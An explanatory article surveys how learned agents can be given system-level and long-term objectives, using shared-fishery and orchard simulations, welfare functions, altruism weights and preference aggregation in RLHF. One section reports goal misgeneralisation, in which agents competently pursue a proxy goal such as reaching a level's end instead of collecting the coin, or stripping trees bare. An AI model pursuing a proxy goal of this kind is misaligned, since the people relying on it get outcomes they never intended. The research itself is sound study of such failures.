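# System-level and long-term objectives for learned agents

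## What does it mean to give a learned agent an objective wider than its own reward?

A learned agent is a computer program that chooses its actions by a rule it learned in training. Learned agents play games, steer robots, time traffic lights and choose what a website shows next. Many of the newest are language models that act through text.

Learned agents are trained using a score, called a reward. The agent tries something, the score goes up or down, and the training procedure shifts the agent towards whatever made it go up. Usually the score measures how well one agent did for itself over a fairly short time. That works when the agent is alone with a task that ends, but it works badly when many agents draw on the same lake, road or audience, or when the damage appears after scoring has stopped. Work on wider objectives changes the score so that it also counts outcomes for other people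 and agents, the condition of the system they share, and consequences that arrive late.

### Reward, return and fitness

Much of this work uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes the basic loop (MARL is multi-agent reinforcement learning). The agent observes the state of its environment, acts, and receives a numerical reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, its mapping from situations to actions.

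Training aims at the return, the sum of all rewards from now on. A reward shrinks by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, for every step that it lies in the future:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A reward ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its value when the discount factor γ is 0.9, but only about 0.01 per cent when γ is 0.4. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of a three-cell corridor in which an agent earns one point for entering the right-hand cell and nothing for anything else. Each attempted step succeeds with probability 0.8. At γ = 0.9, the middle cell is worth 0.976 and the left-hand cell 0.857, although no move out of the left-hand cell earns a reward directly.

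Evolutionary algorithms start with many candidate programs, run each one, use a fitness function to give it a single score, delete the worst candidates and breed new ones from the best. The score applies to the whole candidate, which may be one agent or a group of them. A learning algorithm may be able to trace a reward to a particular action because the reward arrives at a particular step, but a single fitness score doesn't show which action earned it.

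Selection and reinforcement learning still have a lot in common. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that selection makes high-fitness strategies more common in a population, while reinforcement learning makes high-return actions more likely in one agent. Equations of nearly the same form describe both processes. In the paper's games, both also lead from cooperation to defection unless some further mechanism sustains cooperation.

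The most direct way to turn a fitness function into a reward is to choose step-by-step rewards that add up over a lifetime to the fitness of that lifetime. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) takes this method from work by Satinder Singh and colleagues. Other rewards may work better. Singh's group searched exhaustively through possible rewards in 2009, and according to *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021), the reward they found could be an advantage even when it differed from the one the fitness function suggested. A reward should therefore be judged by the condition in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which calls a reward aligned with evolution when an agent that maximises the reward also maximises its fitness. Animals get their rewards from evolution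 over many generations, but in AI the engineer supplies them, as *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out. The engineer therefore also decides whose outcomes count and for how long.

### Five agents and one lake

A shared fishery is one example of that decision. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation, to test whether language models can look after a shared resource. Five agents fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses a catch, and all the catches happen at once. The agents then see who took what and can talk about it. At the end of the month, the remaining stock doubles, up to the lake's limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and nobody can catch anything again. A run lasts at most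 twelve months.

If each agent takes 10 tons, the remaining 50 double to 100, and the agents can repeat this indefinitely. If they take more, the stock shrinks. They gain nothing by taking less from a full lake, because it would also end the month at 100 tons if they left 60.

This is a social dilemma, in which each party does better by taking more but all do worse when all take more. It is best known as the "tragedy of the commons", a phrase that *Beliefs and Cooperation* credits to Garrett Hardin's writing on population growth. Game theorists often study it as a public goods game. Each of k players can put an amount into a pot, which grows by a factor r and is then split equally among all k players. Geng and colleagues require r to be greater than 1, which means the group gains from every contribution, and less than k, which means the contributor gets back less than it put in.

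### Objective, metric and learned goal

In the fishery, an agent's reward is its own catch in tons. Piatti and colleagues judge a run by how many months the stock stays above 5 tons, how the group's total catch compares with the 600 tons it could sustainably take in a year, how equally the agents share the fish, and how often an agent's catch exceeds the sustainable limit. None of these measures is part of any agent's reward. A run can also score well on one and badly on another. If five agents each take 20 tons in the first month, they get a perfect score for equality but wipe out the stock, and their total catch is only 100 of a possible 600 tons.

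The reward here is the training objective, the quantity that training increases. The other numbers are metrics, which people use afterwards to judge the result. The two are easy to confuse, perhaps because the total reward normally serves as both when there is a single agent. Maisonhaute and colleagues explain that this doesn't work with several agents, because a rise in one agent's reward may lower another's. Somebody therefore has to define success for the whole system, and their framework keeps the reward and the evaluation criteria in separate modules. A healthy lake at the end of an experiment is therefore no evidence that anyone trained the agents to keep it healthy. The language models in GovSim, for example, played the fishery simulation from written instructions, without any training on it.

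An agent can learn a goal that differs from its training objective, even when that objective is a good one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an example much like the fishery, with trees instead of fish. An agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. It learns continually in an environment that is never reset. At first it is so clumsy that every improvement in chopping raises its reward, so its experience fits "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" equally well. Once it becomes competent, it strips most of its environments bare and earns almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learns to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remain. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and had no further chance to learn to conserve them.

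Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but competently pursues the wrong goal. The tree example fits slightly awkwardly, since it could equally be called unfinished learning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a clearer example, in which an agent gets a reward if and only if it collects a coin. The agent learns to go to the end of the level, because during training this nearly always meant collecting the coin. "Goal" in this literature can describe behaviour, and the definition Shah and colleagues use does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

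Researchers can measure the gap. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scored a simulated mouse on the true task of finding cheese and on a proxy, reaching the corner of the maze. The proxy score played no part in training. Mice that did badly at the true task could still be good at reaching the corner, which rules out plain incompetence and points to a wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally states the general lesson that two goals can produce identical behaviour throughout training and different behaviour afterwards. If the training environment is ambiguous between them, good training scores cannot show which one the agent has.

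The order of training matters too. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one target and then on another. They then offered each agent pairs of objects in 276 test environments. A single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs, although nothing in training had fixed those preferences. Preferences from the first stage also survived the second. The experiment used only toy mazes, but it gives a reason to be cautious about training an agent on its own reward first and adding a system-level objective later.

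### Scope and horizon

A designer can widen an agent's objective in scope and in horizon, independently of each other. Scope is whose outcomes count. It ranges from an individual reward, which depends only on what the agent gains, to a system-level objective, which the designer computes from the state or outcomes of the whole system. Horizon is how late an outcome can arrive and still count, and the discount factor largely sets it.

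In the fishery both come down to a decision about one ton of fish. Suppose the harvest will leave less than 50 tons in the lake, so that growth has not hit the limit. An agent can catch one more ton now, which is worth 1 to it. If it leaves the ton, next month there are two. Suppose also that N agents share next month's fish equally. The agent that held back then gets 2/N tons, and the month's delay reduces their value to 2γ/N. A selfish agent leaves the ton only if

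2γ/N ≥ 1.

For the group it makes no difference who catches the two tons, so the group should leave the ton if

2γ ≥ 1.

With five agents, the discounted value of a ton left in the lake works out as follows.

| Whose catch counts | γ = 0.4 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's own | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| All five agents' | 0.8 | 1.8 |

Catching the ton now is worth 1, so an agent leaves it in the lake only if its objective has both a wide scope and a long horizon. With five agents, a selfish agent would catch the ton however patient it was, because it would need a γ of at least 2.5 to leave it, and γ cannot exceed 1. A sole owner of the lake would need a γ of only 0.5.

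A wider objective does not replace a longer horizon either. At γ = 0.4, agents that care about everyone's catch as much as their own still empty the lake. This is optimal for them, because a ton left in the lake becomes two tons next month, which are worth only 0.8 of a ton today. In public goods terms, leaving a ton is a contribution with r = 2γ. At γ = 0.9, r is 1.8, which lies between 1 and 5, so the agents face a social dilemma. At γ = 0.4, r is 0.8 and there is no dilemma, because taking all the fish maximizes discounted reward for both the individual and the group.

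An evolutionary model shows a similar limit to foresight. In *The evolution of forecasting for decision making in dynamic environments* (2021), a population of only short-sighted types went through repeated oscillations, a "catastrophe of the commons". Types that forecast the future could end these oscillations, but the population's fitness stayed below what a suitable fixed mix of the two types would have achieved, so the tragedy of the commons remained.

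The rule for leaving a ton is a one-step approximation, because it values the two tons as if somebody catches them next month and leaves out any response by the other agents. This matters little for the group, because taking 50 tons a month forever has a discounted value of 50/(1 − γ) and emptying a full lake at once gives 100, so the threshold is again γ = 0.5.

A selfish agent's best choice depends heavily on whether the others keep to equal shares. Suppose the other four agents take exactly 10 tons each month whatever happens. The fifth can take the remaining 60 tons once, or take 10 tons a month forever, which has a discounted value of 100 at γ = 0.9. Restraint is therefore the better choice even for an agent that cares only about its own catch. But agents that are still learning are less dependable. When Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026), in *Kant-Q*, trained selfish learners on this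 fishery at γ = 0.9, the lake collapsed in the first month, although the best policy for all five to follow together was to take 10 tons each.

Neighbours who retaliate can also make restraint pay. Geng and colleagues analyse a repeated game in which a player can pay a cost c to give the other player a benefit b. One strategy, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, cooperates after both players made the same choice and defects after they made different ones. Against it, a player that defects once collects b, gets nothing in the next round while both defect, and is back in mutual cooperation in the round after that. A player that keeps cooperating collects b − c in both of those rounds. Cooperation is therefore the better choice when

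(b − c)(1 + γ) > b, which is the same as γ > c/(b − c).

With b = 5 and c = 1, any γ above 0.25 is high enough. In simulations with γ = 0.999, purely self-interested learners that began by always defecting switched to this strategy.

A worsening environment can also deter defection. In another of their games, any defection moves both players into a degraded state where cooperation yields less, and only mutual cooperation restores the good state. Learners can then sustain unconditional cooperation if γ exceeds c divided by the difference between the benefits of cooperation in the two states. This game is closer to the lake, where overfishing brings its own punishment. But the punishment falls on everyone, and it deters less as the group grows. In a version for k players, each defector adds to the risk of degradation, and the pot is multiplied by 2.8 in the good state and 1.2 in the bad one.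 With γ close to 1, the condition Geng and colleagues derive allows stable unconditional cooperation in groups of up to four.

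## How can the interests of many parties be combined into one objective?

The fishery calculation widened an agent's objective by adding up everyone's catch. Addition is easy when everyone wants fish, but it is still a choice, because a total leaves out how the catch is divided. "Welfare function" is economists' term for a rule that combines many parties' outcomes into one number. Agents trained on different welfare functions can behave very differently, even if the designer counts the same parties over the same horizon.

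### Sum, product and minimum

The utilitarian rule adds up the outcomes. The Nash rule, also known as proportional fairness, multiplies them, which ranks outcomes in the same order as adding up their logarithms. The egalitarian rule counts only the smallest outcome, much as some evolutionary experiments score a group by its weakest member. Suppose that four parties can have any one of these outcomes:

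| Outcome | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 4, 4, 4 | 42 | 1,920 | 4 |
| 12, 9, 8, 7 | 36 | 6,048 | 7 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 32 | 4,096 | 8 |

The sum, the minimum and the product each rank a different allocation highest. The sum is highest when one party gets 30, because that outweighs everything the other three lose. The minimum is highest when each party gets 8, even though moving to 12, 9, 8, 7 would give two parties 5 more between them and take only 1 from a third. The product is a compromise. Doubling one party's outcome exactly offsets halving another's, so raising one party from 4 to 8 counts as much as raising another from 15 to 30. The product is zero if any party gets nothing.

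The rules rely on different assumptions about how one party's gain compares with another's. Suppose we measure the first party's outcome in units ten times as large, so that its 30, 12 and 8 become 3, 1.2 and 0.8. The outcomes themselves haven't changed, but the sum is now largest for the middle row (25.2, against 15 and 24.8) and the minimum is now largest for the top row. The product is still largest for the middle row, because all three products have shrunk by the same factor. The product does depend on where zero lies. If every party already owned 100 and the designer counted that as well, the product would be largest for the top row, while the sum and the minimum would be largest for the same rows as before.

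Anyone who uses the sum has to assume that a unit is worth the same to every party. The minimum requires a way to tell who is worse off. The product requires neither, but it does require a meaningful zero for each party, such as what that party would have if nobody cooperated.

The best-known argument for the sum is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. It shows that if society's preferences obey the standard axioms for choice under risk, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, then society's preferences can be represented by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Anyone who accepts both premises must therefore reject the product and the minimum as ways to combine utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026)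 uses the theorem to justify its weighted sum.

The usual objection to maximizing the sum is that it can demand too much of one person. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a healthy person who would be obliged to donate a kidney to a stranger because the stranger gains more than the donor loses.

### The altruism weight

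A designer may want an agent to care about others without caring about them as much as about itself. The usual way to do this is with an altruism weight α (alpha):

objective = own payoff + α × (sum of everyone else's payoffs).

At α = 0 the agent is selfish. At α = 1 every agent has the same objective, the utilitarian sum.

The weight that makes cooperation stable is easy to work out in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a social dilemma for two players. Say that each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator 1. Against a cooperator, an altruistic player scores 3 + 3α by cooperating and 4 + α by defecting. It has no reason to defect if

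3 + 3α ≥ 4 + α, which is the same as α ≥ 0.5.

In general, the threshold is the defector's gain divided by the other player's loss. Here the defector gains 1 and the other player loses 2.

Xu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to logarithms of the payoffs, which turns full altruism into the Nash rule. The threshold becomes

α ≥ (ln 4 − ln 3) / (ln 3 − ln 1) ≈ 0.26.

The logarithmic threshold is lower because the victim's fall from 3 to 1 is proportionally much larger than the defector's rise from 3 to 4. Agents therefore need only half as much altruism, but this figure depends on the zero point. If both players receive an extra 10 whatever they do, the plain threshold stays at 0.5 and the logarithmic one rises to 0.44.

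A more serious problem is that the threshold only guarantees that players who already cooperate will continue. With plain payoffs and α above 0.5, cooperating is also the better reply to a defector, so mutual defection is not stable. With logarithms, a player facing a defector scores (1 + α) ln 2 by defecting and ln 1 + α ln 4, or 2α ln 2, by cooperating, so cooperating is better only if α is greater than 1. For any α between 0.26 and 1, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, and if two players start out defecting, neither gains by switching alone.

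The fishery works the same way. A selfish agent compared 1 ton now with its own share of next month's fish, 2γ/N. An altruistic agent also counts the other N − 1 shares at α each, so it leaves the ton if

(2γ/N) × (1 + α(N − 1)) ≥ 1.

At γ = 0.9, five agents need an α of about 0.44. The threshold rises to about 0.55 with 200 agents and never passes 0.56, however large the group. It rises so little because each of the others gets a smaller share in a bigger group, but there are more of them to care about. The agents' patience, γ, matters more than group size. At γ = 0.4, five agents would need an α of 1.3, so each would have to care more about every other agent than about itself.

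A constant α per person still changes the make-up of the objective. Among 200 agents at the threshold, the other 199 together weigh about 110 times as much as any one agent's own interests. Almost all changes in an agent's score then come from other agents' actions, which makes the score hard to learn from.

### Proportional fairness over many steps

Xu and colleagues tested the Nash rule in a game where agents have to learn over many steps. They replace each payoff with an agent's expected return, V, so that agent i maximises

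log Vᵢ + α × (sum of log Vⱼ over all other agents j).

The logarithm applies to the whole return rather than to each step's reward, so an agent can work in the morning and eat in the afternoon without this counting as unfair. In training, the logarithm effectively divides each agent's gains by the return that agent already expects. An extra apple therefore counts ten times as much for an agent that expects 2 apples as for one that expects 20.

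The game, CleanUp, is set in an orchard beside a river. Agents earn a reward for each apple they harvest, but apples stop growing when the river is too polluted, and an agent can't harvest while it cleans. Xu and colleagues trained seven agents, each with its own neural networks and a view of only the squares around it, in episodes of 100 steps. They first compared the Nash rule with the sum at α = 1. Under the Nash rule, the group reached about 120 apples an episode, and all seven agents harvested similar amounts. Under the sum, the group levelled off near 40. Two agents did the harvesting while the others cleaned or did nothing. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 for equal shares and approaches 1 as one party takes everything, was close to 0.8.

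Agents trained to maximise the total number of apples ended up with a third as many as agents trained for fairness. That could not have happened if training had found the best policy for each objective, because no policy produces a larger total than the best policy for the total. The experiment therefore shows that the total was harder to learn from, at least for these algorithms, and not that fairness is more productive. Xu and colleagues suggest that an agent rewarded for the total gets stuck in a poor role because it collects reward for apples that others pick, whatever it does itself.

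The results for other values of α also fit this interpretation. Among agents trained with the Nash rule, the group at α = 0.7 ate the most apples and the fully altruistic group did worst. Performance also dropped at α = 0.2, where agents were less willing to clean the river. A second, much noisier algorithm did best at α = 0.5. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, more altruism never makes cooperation less stable.

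The evidence comes from a single, fairly easy environment. Xu and colleagues note that apples grew back fast enough for seven agents to put little pressure on the supply. They have no proof that their algorithms converge. They also added the fairness term to a standard training method without showing that the method still guarantees steady improvement.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes et al., 2018) introduced CleanUp in an earlier attempt at the same problem. An inequity-averse agent receives its own reward minus a penalty for having less than others (envy) and for having more (guilt). Guilt gives a harvester a reason to clean, and envy gives an agent a reason to punish those who take too much. However, the penalty depends only on differences between agents, so it is zero both when everyone has 8 and when everyone has nothing. Only the agent's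 own reward gives it a reason to prefer the first outcome.

### One reward model for everybody

Apples are easy to count. Nobody has a comparable count of how much a chatbot's answer is worth to the person reading it, so developers ask people to compare answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses and pick the better one. A reward model, which is a trained network that predicts how good a response is, learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the language model to score well on it. Most of this work assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers response y to response z depends only on the difference in reward:

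P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))).

A difference of 1 gives a 73 per cent chance and a difference of 3 gives 95 per cent.

Developers usually pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward model. That reward model is also a welfare function, though nobody chose it as one. Wojtowicz and colleagues showed that the trained model has the same average effect on each person's welfare as answering each question by picking a labeller at random and copying their choice. This result assumes that people's utilities are linear in a fixed set of features and that the mix of questions is the same in use as in training.

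This can go badly wrong when a few people care a great deal. Suppose nine people slightly prefer answer A, each gaining 1 from it, and a tenth person would gain 20 from answer B. The total gain is larger for B, at 20 compared with 9. But if everyone reliably picks the answer they prefer, A wins 90 per cent of the comparisons and the model gives A nine times out of ten.

Unreliable labellers are actually helpful here. People who hardly care tend to answer inconsistently, so the noise carries some information about strength of feeling. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use a measure of the damage called distortion. It is the average welfare from the best fixed mix of responses, divided by the average welfare that people actually get. If each person answers one comparison and utilities run from 0 to 1, no method can guarantee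 a distortion below

(β/2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1),

however many people it asks. Here β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. The limit, which Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang derived in 2025, is 1.08 at β = 1 and about 5 at β = 10. These are worst cases, but more data of the same kind doesn't remove them.

### One reward model per group

An early response to this problem was to stop pooling everyone's preferences into a single reward model. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved that such a model must fit a group worse the more unusual the group's preferences are and the smaller its share of the data. In their film review example, a majority wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted short ones. The model trained on one pooled reward wrote very positive reviews and ignored length.

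Their remedy sorts annotators into groups by alternating between two steps, assigning people to the reward model that fits them and refitting each model to its people. It then trains the language model on the egalitarian rule:

maximise the smallest, over all groups, of (average reward for the group − a penalty for drifting from the original model).

Comparing groups is the weak point of taking the minimum across separately trained reward models. Bradley–Terry choices depend only on differences in reward, so adding 5 to every reward in one group's model would fit that group's answers just as well, but it could change which group counts as worst off. The scale is also doubtful, because someone who answers erratically looks the same as someone who cares very little. The designer therefore needs to get a common zero and a common unit from another source. Wojtowicz and colleagues set the zero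 by measuring each person's gain over a model that picks between the two responses at random.

A more practical problem is that the egalitarian method works poorly for small groups. When Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with fewer and fewer minority annotators, the minority's results got worse. They approached the majority's only once the minority made up roughly 20 per cent of the population. The method learns each group's reward model from that group's answers alone, so with little data from a small group, training optimises for a poor estimate of what the group wants.

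In Mukherjee and colleagues' reward model, all the groups share one layer, which learns general traits of a good answer from everyone's comparisons. Each group has only its own short list of weights on those traits. In tests on sentiment, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, this beat the older method by up to 20 per cent in win rate, with the clearest advantage when the minority was small. It should help least when a group wants something no other group cares about, since only that group's own comparisons contain information about it.

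In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) also trained a reward model per cluster, and reported that accuracy rose from 46.9 to 67.9 per cent. I would not put much weight on this result because it comes from 60 simulated raters, the pooled model did worse than chance, and the "majority" and "minority" groups were all the same size.

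Brodkey and colleagues drop the requirement that everyone gets the same answer. A chatbot with user accounts has some information about each user and can respond differently to different people. Suppose there are two possible responses, and each gives a utility of 1 to a different half of the users and 0 to the rest. Using the same mix of responses for everyone yields an average utility of 0.5, while giving each user the response they prefer yields 1.

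Groups' interests are hard to combine because groups overlap. One user may be elderly, a nurse and a beginner at cooking, but can receive only one answer. Training separately on every combination of K groups could mean 2^K training problems with hardly any data in each. Brodkey and colleagues instead train a single policy so that no group would, on average, much prefer any fixed mix of responses to what the policy gives it. The number of people they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but also in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. They tested the method on real people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that ignores groups.

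Tailoring outcomes to each person works for coffee and for much of what chatbots do, but not for a shared resource such as the fish in a lake, where the amount is the same for everyone.

### Floors and honest answers

When everyone must share one outcome, a designer can combine the sum and the minimum by setting a floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise a weighted sum on condition that nobody falls below a chosen level. For the four parties in the table, any floor up to 4 selects 30, 4, 4, 4. A floor above 4 and up to 7 selects 12, 9, 8, 7. A higher floor selects equal shares. The highest achievable floor gives the egalitarian rule. A floor has the same effect as giving extra weight in the sum to exactly those people who would otherwise fall below it.

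They tried this on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language-model responses. Under the plain sum, pooled RLHF or a rule that follows a randomly chosen person, some people did worse than if the model had picked responses at random. Floors removed those losses. The average fell as the floor rose, and nearly all of that drop came from a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with most others'.

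All these rules depend on people reporting their preferences honestly. A rule that counts strength of feeling gives everyone a reason to exaggerate, because claiming a gain of 20 moves the sum further than claiming a gain of 1. Voting question by question removes this incentive, since each person can only say which side they are on, and following a randomly chosen person removes it too. But both methods ignore how strongly people feel, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that following a random person can lose almost all of the achievable welfare in the worst case. The loss was limited in their four datasets, which also covered kidney allocation, food donations and trolley problems. The worst case requires a small group with very strong feelings opposed to a large majority with weak ones, and they did not find that pattern.

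### Learning the weights a society puts on its values

People can disagree because they want different things, or because they give different weight to the same things. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) models the second case. It assumes that a society roughly agrees on what each value means but disagrees about how much each one matters. A firefighter, for example, may weigh professionalism (good practice) against proximity (saving lives no matter what).

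In their method, each agent compares two courses of action, first on each value separately and then overall. The method learns one reward per value, shared by the whole society, from the comparisons on single values. It learns several sets of weights from the overall preferences and assigns each agent to the set that best predicts its choices. It then trains a policy for each cluster of agents and collects new comparisons from the agents, based on what those policies do. The new comparisons matter because a reward that ranks old examples correctly may still be wrong about behaviour that nobody has compared.

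In the firefighting simulation, 15 agents held five different sets of weights. The learned clusters reproduced about 97 per cent of the agents' overall preferences, compared with 92 per cent for an existing method. In a driving simulation, 28 agents held 14 different sets of weights for reaching the destination, safety and comfort. Four to six learned clusters reproduced 91 per cent of their overall preferences, compared with 89 per cent for the existing method.

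The simulated agents were an easy test for the method because their preferences were weighted sums of values with agreed meanings. Real people may well mean different things by "safety". The method also produces only a set of clusters, each with its own policy. If the society needs one policy, someone still has to choose whether to combine the clusters by sum, product or minimum.

### Who counts, and who sets the weights

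There may be no fully satisfactory way to combine many parties' interests. Suppose one person ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so majority voting gives no ranking. More generally, Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one can always respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options only by how people rank those two, and avoid making one person a dictator.

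Current methods run into this. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons can act like a Borda count, in which an option scores a point for every option ranked below it. If three people rank A over B over C and two rank B over C over A, then B wins the Borda count by 7 points to A's 6. Without C, which nobody ranks first, A wins by 3 to 2. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, 2026) surveys the conditions under which alignment methods provably break requirements like these.

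One way around the theorem is to consider only the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) describes this approach as common. It is safe but doesn't narrow the choice much, since all three outcomes in the table of four parties are on the front.

I think a better reply is that Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, while welfare functions also use how much each party gains. If we know those amounts, we can add them, multiply them or take the smallest without contradiction. This requires assumptions about how to compare different people's gains, and comparisons between chatbot answers give those assumptions only weak support.

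Another solution is to choose at random. In the A, B, C example, if each option has a one-third chance, no single option beats the lottery on average. Nash learning from human feedback trains language models towards such lotteries, and Brodkey and colleagues report that it achieves the best possible worst-case distortion when everyone must get the same lottery.

These methods don't determine whose preferences are combined. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that if the labels come from an unrepresentative group of contractors, the model optimises what that group's pooled answers imply, which shouldn't be called society's preferences. People who are affected by a system but don't use it provide no labels.

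Forster, Müllner and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Agents*, propose giving such people a representative. In their design for travel recommendations, separate language-model agents represent tourists, businesses such as hotels, and third parties such as local residents. Each agent ranks the destinations, and a voting rule combines the rankings. They have not yet run experiments with this design. It allows a designer to split one stakeholder into several agents, which can change that stakeholder's weight. A stakeholder with two identical agents counts twice in a vote or a sum, but the extra agent makes no difference under the egalitarian rule.

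Wojtowicz and colleagues accept that explicit weights and floors concentrate power in whoever sets them, but argue that pooled RLHF already sets weights through its choice of labellers, without requiring anyone to state them. They leave open who should decide. One option would be to ask people which allocation rule they prefer, but someone would still have to choose whom to ask. A designer could also influence the result by choosing whom to count. A floor lowers the average for everyone else mostly because of a few people, so leaving those few out would raise that average.

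## How is the health of a system measured and traded off against other goals?

A welfare function combines what the parties get, but it may leave out the condition of whatever they share. Two groups can catch the same amount of fish in a year but leave their lakes in very different condition. A designer who wants to include the lake's condition in the objective needs a way to measure it and a rule for how much of the other goals to give up for it.

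### Four measures of a shared orchard

One early set of numbers comes from a simulated orchard. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, let agents pick apples there for 1,000 steps at a time. An apple grows back faster when more unpicked apples surround it, and a patch that agents have picked bare stays bare until the next episode. Agents can also fire a beam that puts another agent out of the game for 25 steps. Each agent learns separately, from its own apples only. The researchers described the group with four measures:

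| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | The whole group's reward, divided by the number of steps |
| Equality | 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' totals |
| Sustainability | The average step at which agents collect reward |
| Peace | The average number of agents not in time-out |

If agent i collects Rᵢ in total and there are N agents, then

equality = 1 − (sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all i and j) / (2N × sum of all Rᵢ).

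With twelve agents, this measure of equality ranges from 1/12, when one agent takes everything, to 1, when all agents get the same amount. As in the fishery, equality can be perfect even when there is little to share. Efficiency is a total, so it doesn't show how the apples were divided.

Sustainability is the most misleading of the four because it measures when agents collect, not how much. In GovSim's lake, five agents can catch a total of 50 tons a month for a year. Their sustainability score is the average month in which they collect, which is 6.5. If they instead catch 90 tons in the first month, the depleted stock can replace only 10 tons in each later month. Catching those 10 tons every month keeps the score at 6.5, but the year's total falls from 600 tons to 200. If they wait until the twelfth month and then empty the lake, the score rises to 12.

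Agents can score high on peace while depleting the orchard. For about the first 900 episodes of training, the agents were still poor at harvesting and the trees stayed full. They found no benefit in the tagging beam and stopped using it, so peace rose. As they improved, they began to overharvest. At the low point, they stripped the orchard by about halfway through each episode and collected fewer than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. From about episode 1,500, they began tagging one another, which took harvesters out of the orchard and gave the apples time to grow back. Efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels while peace kept falling. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably.

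Equality fell too. When only one agent in twelve had the beam, it took over a territory, harvested it sustainably and collected more than the others. Inequality was also higher on maps where agents could keep one another out.

Perolat and colleagues conclude that no single number can adequately track such a system. They used their four numbers only to observe it, though a designer could also train agents on them, for instance through a reward model. The four together still don't measure how many apples are left on the trees when an episode ends, so a designer who cares about the stock has to measure it directly.

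### Weighted sums

The simplest way to trade goals off is to add them up with weights. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) gives the usual form for language models:

objective = w₁ × (average of reward 1) + w₂ × (average of reward 2) + … − (penalty for drifting from the original model).

The weights are never negative and add up to 1, but they mean little unless the metrics are on the same scale. In the orchard, sustainability has a maximum of 1,000 and equality a maximum of 1. With equal weights, harvesting one step later on average would count for more than going from total inequality to perfect equality.

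Designers often rescale each goal to run from 0 to 1, but rescaling also changes how much each goal counts. If the lowest equality in the data is 0.7, stretching the range 0.7 to 1 to cover 0 to 1 makes each point of equality count more than three times as much. A common scale also doesn't guarantee balance. *FIRM* (2025) trained language models to be helpful, harmless and concise, with a conciseness score between 0 and 1 that fell as answers ran over a set length. Its method improved all three, but a competing method collapsed towards a trivial solution. According to *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, training on one combined reward favours whichever goals are easiest to improve.

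Weighted sums can also fail to select a balanced outcome, whatever the weights. Suppose there are two goals and three possible outcomes: (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). With weight w on the first goal and 1 − w on the second, the outcomes score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so no weights select (4, 4). Multiplying the two values does select it, because the products are 0, 0 and 16.

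All three outcomes are on the Pareto front, since moving from any of them to another makes one goal worse. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that no linear weighting favours a solution in a concave (inward-bending) part of the front. If the compromise had been (6, 6), any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would have selected it.

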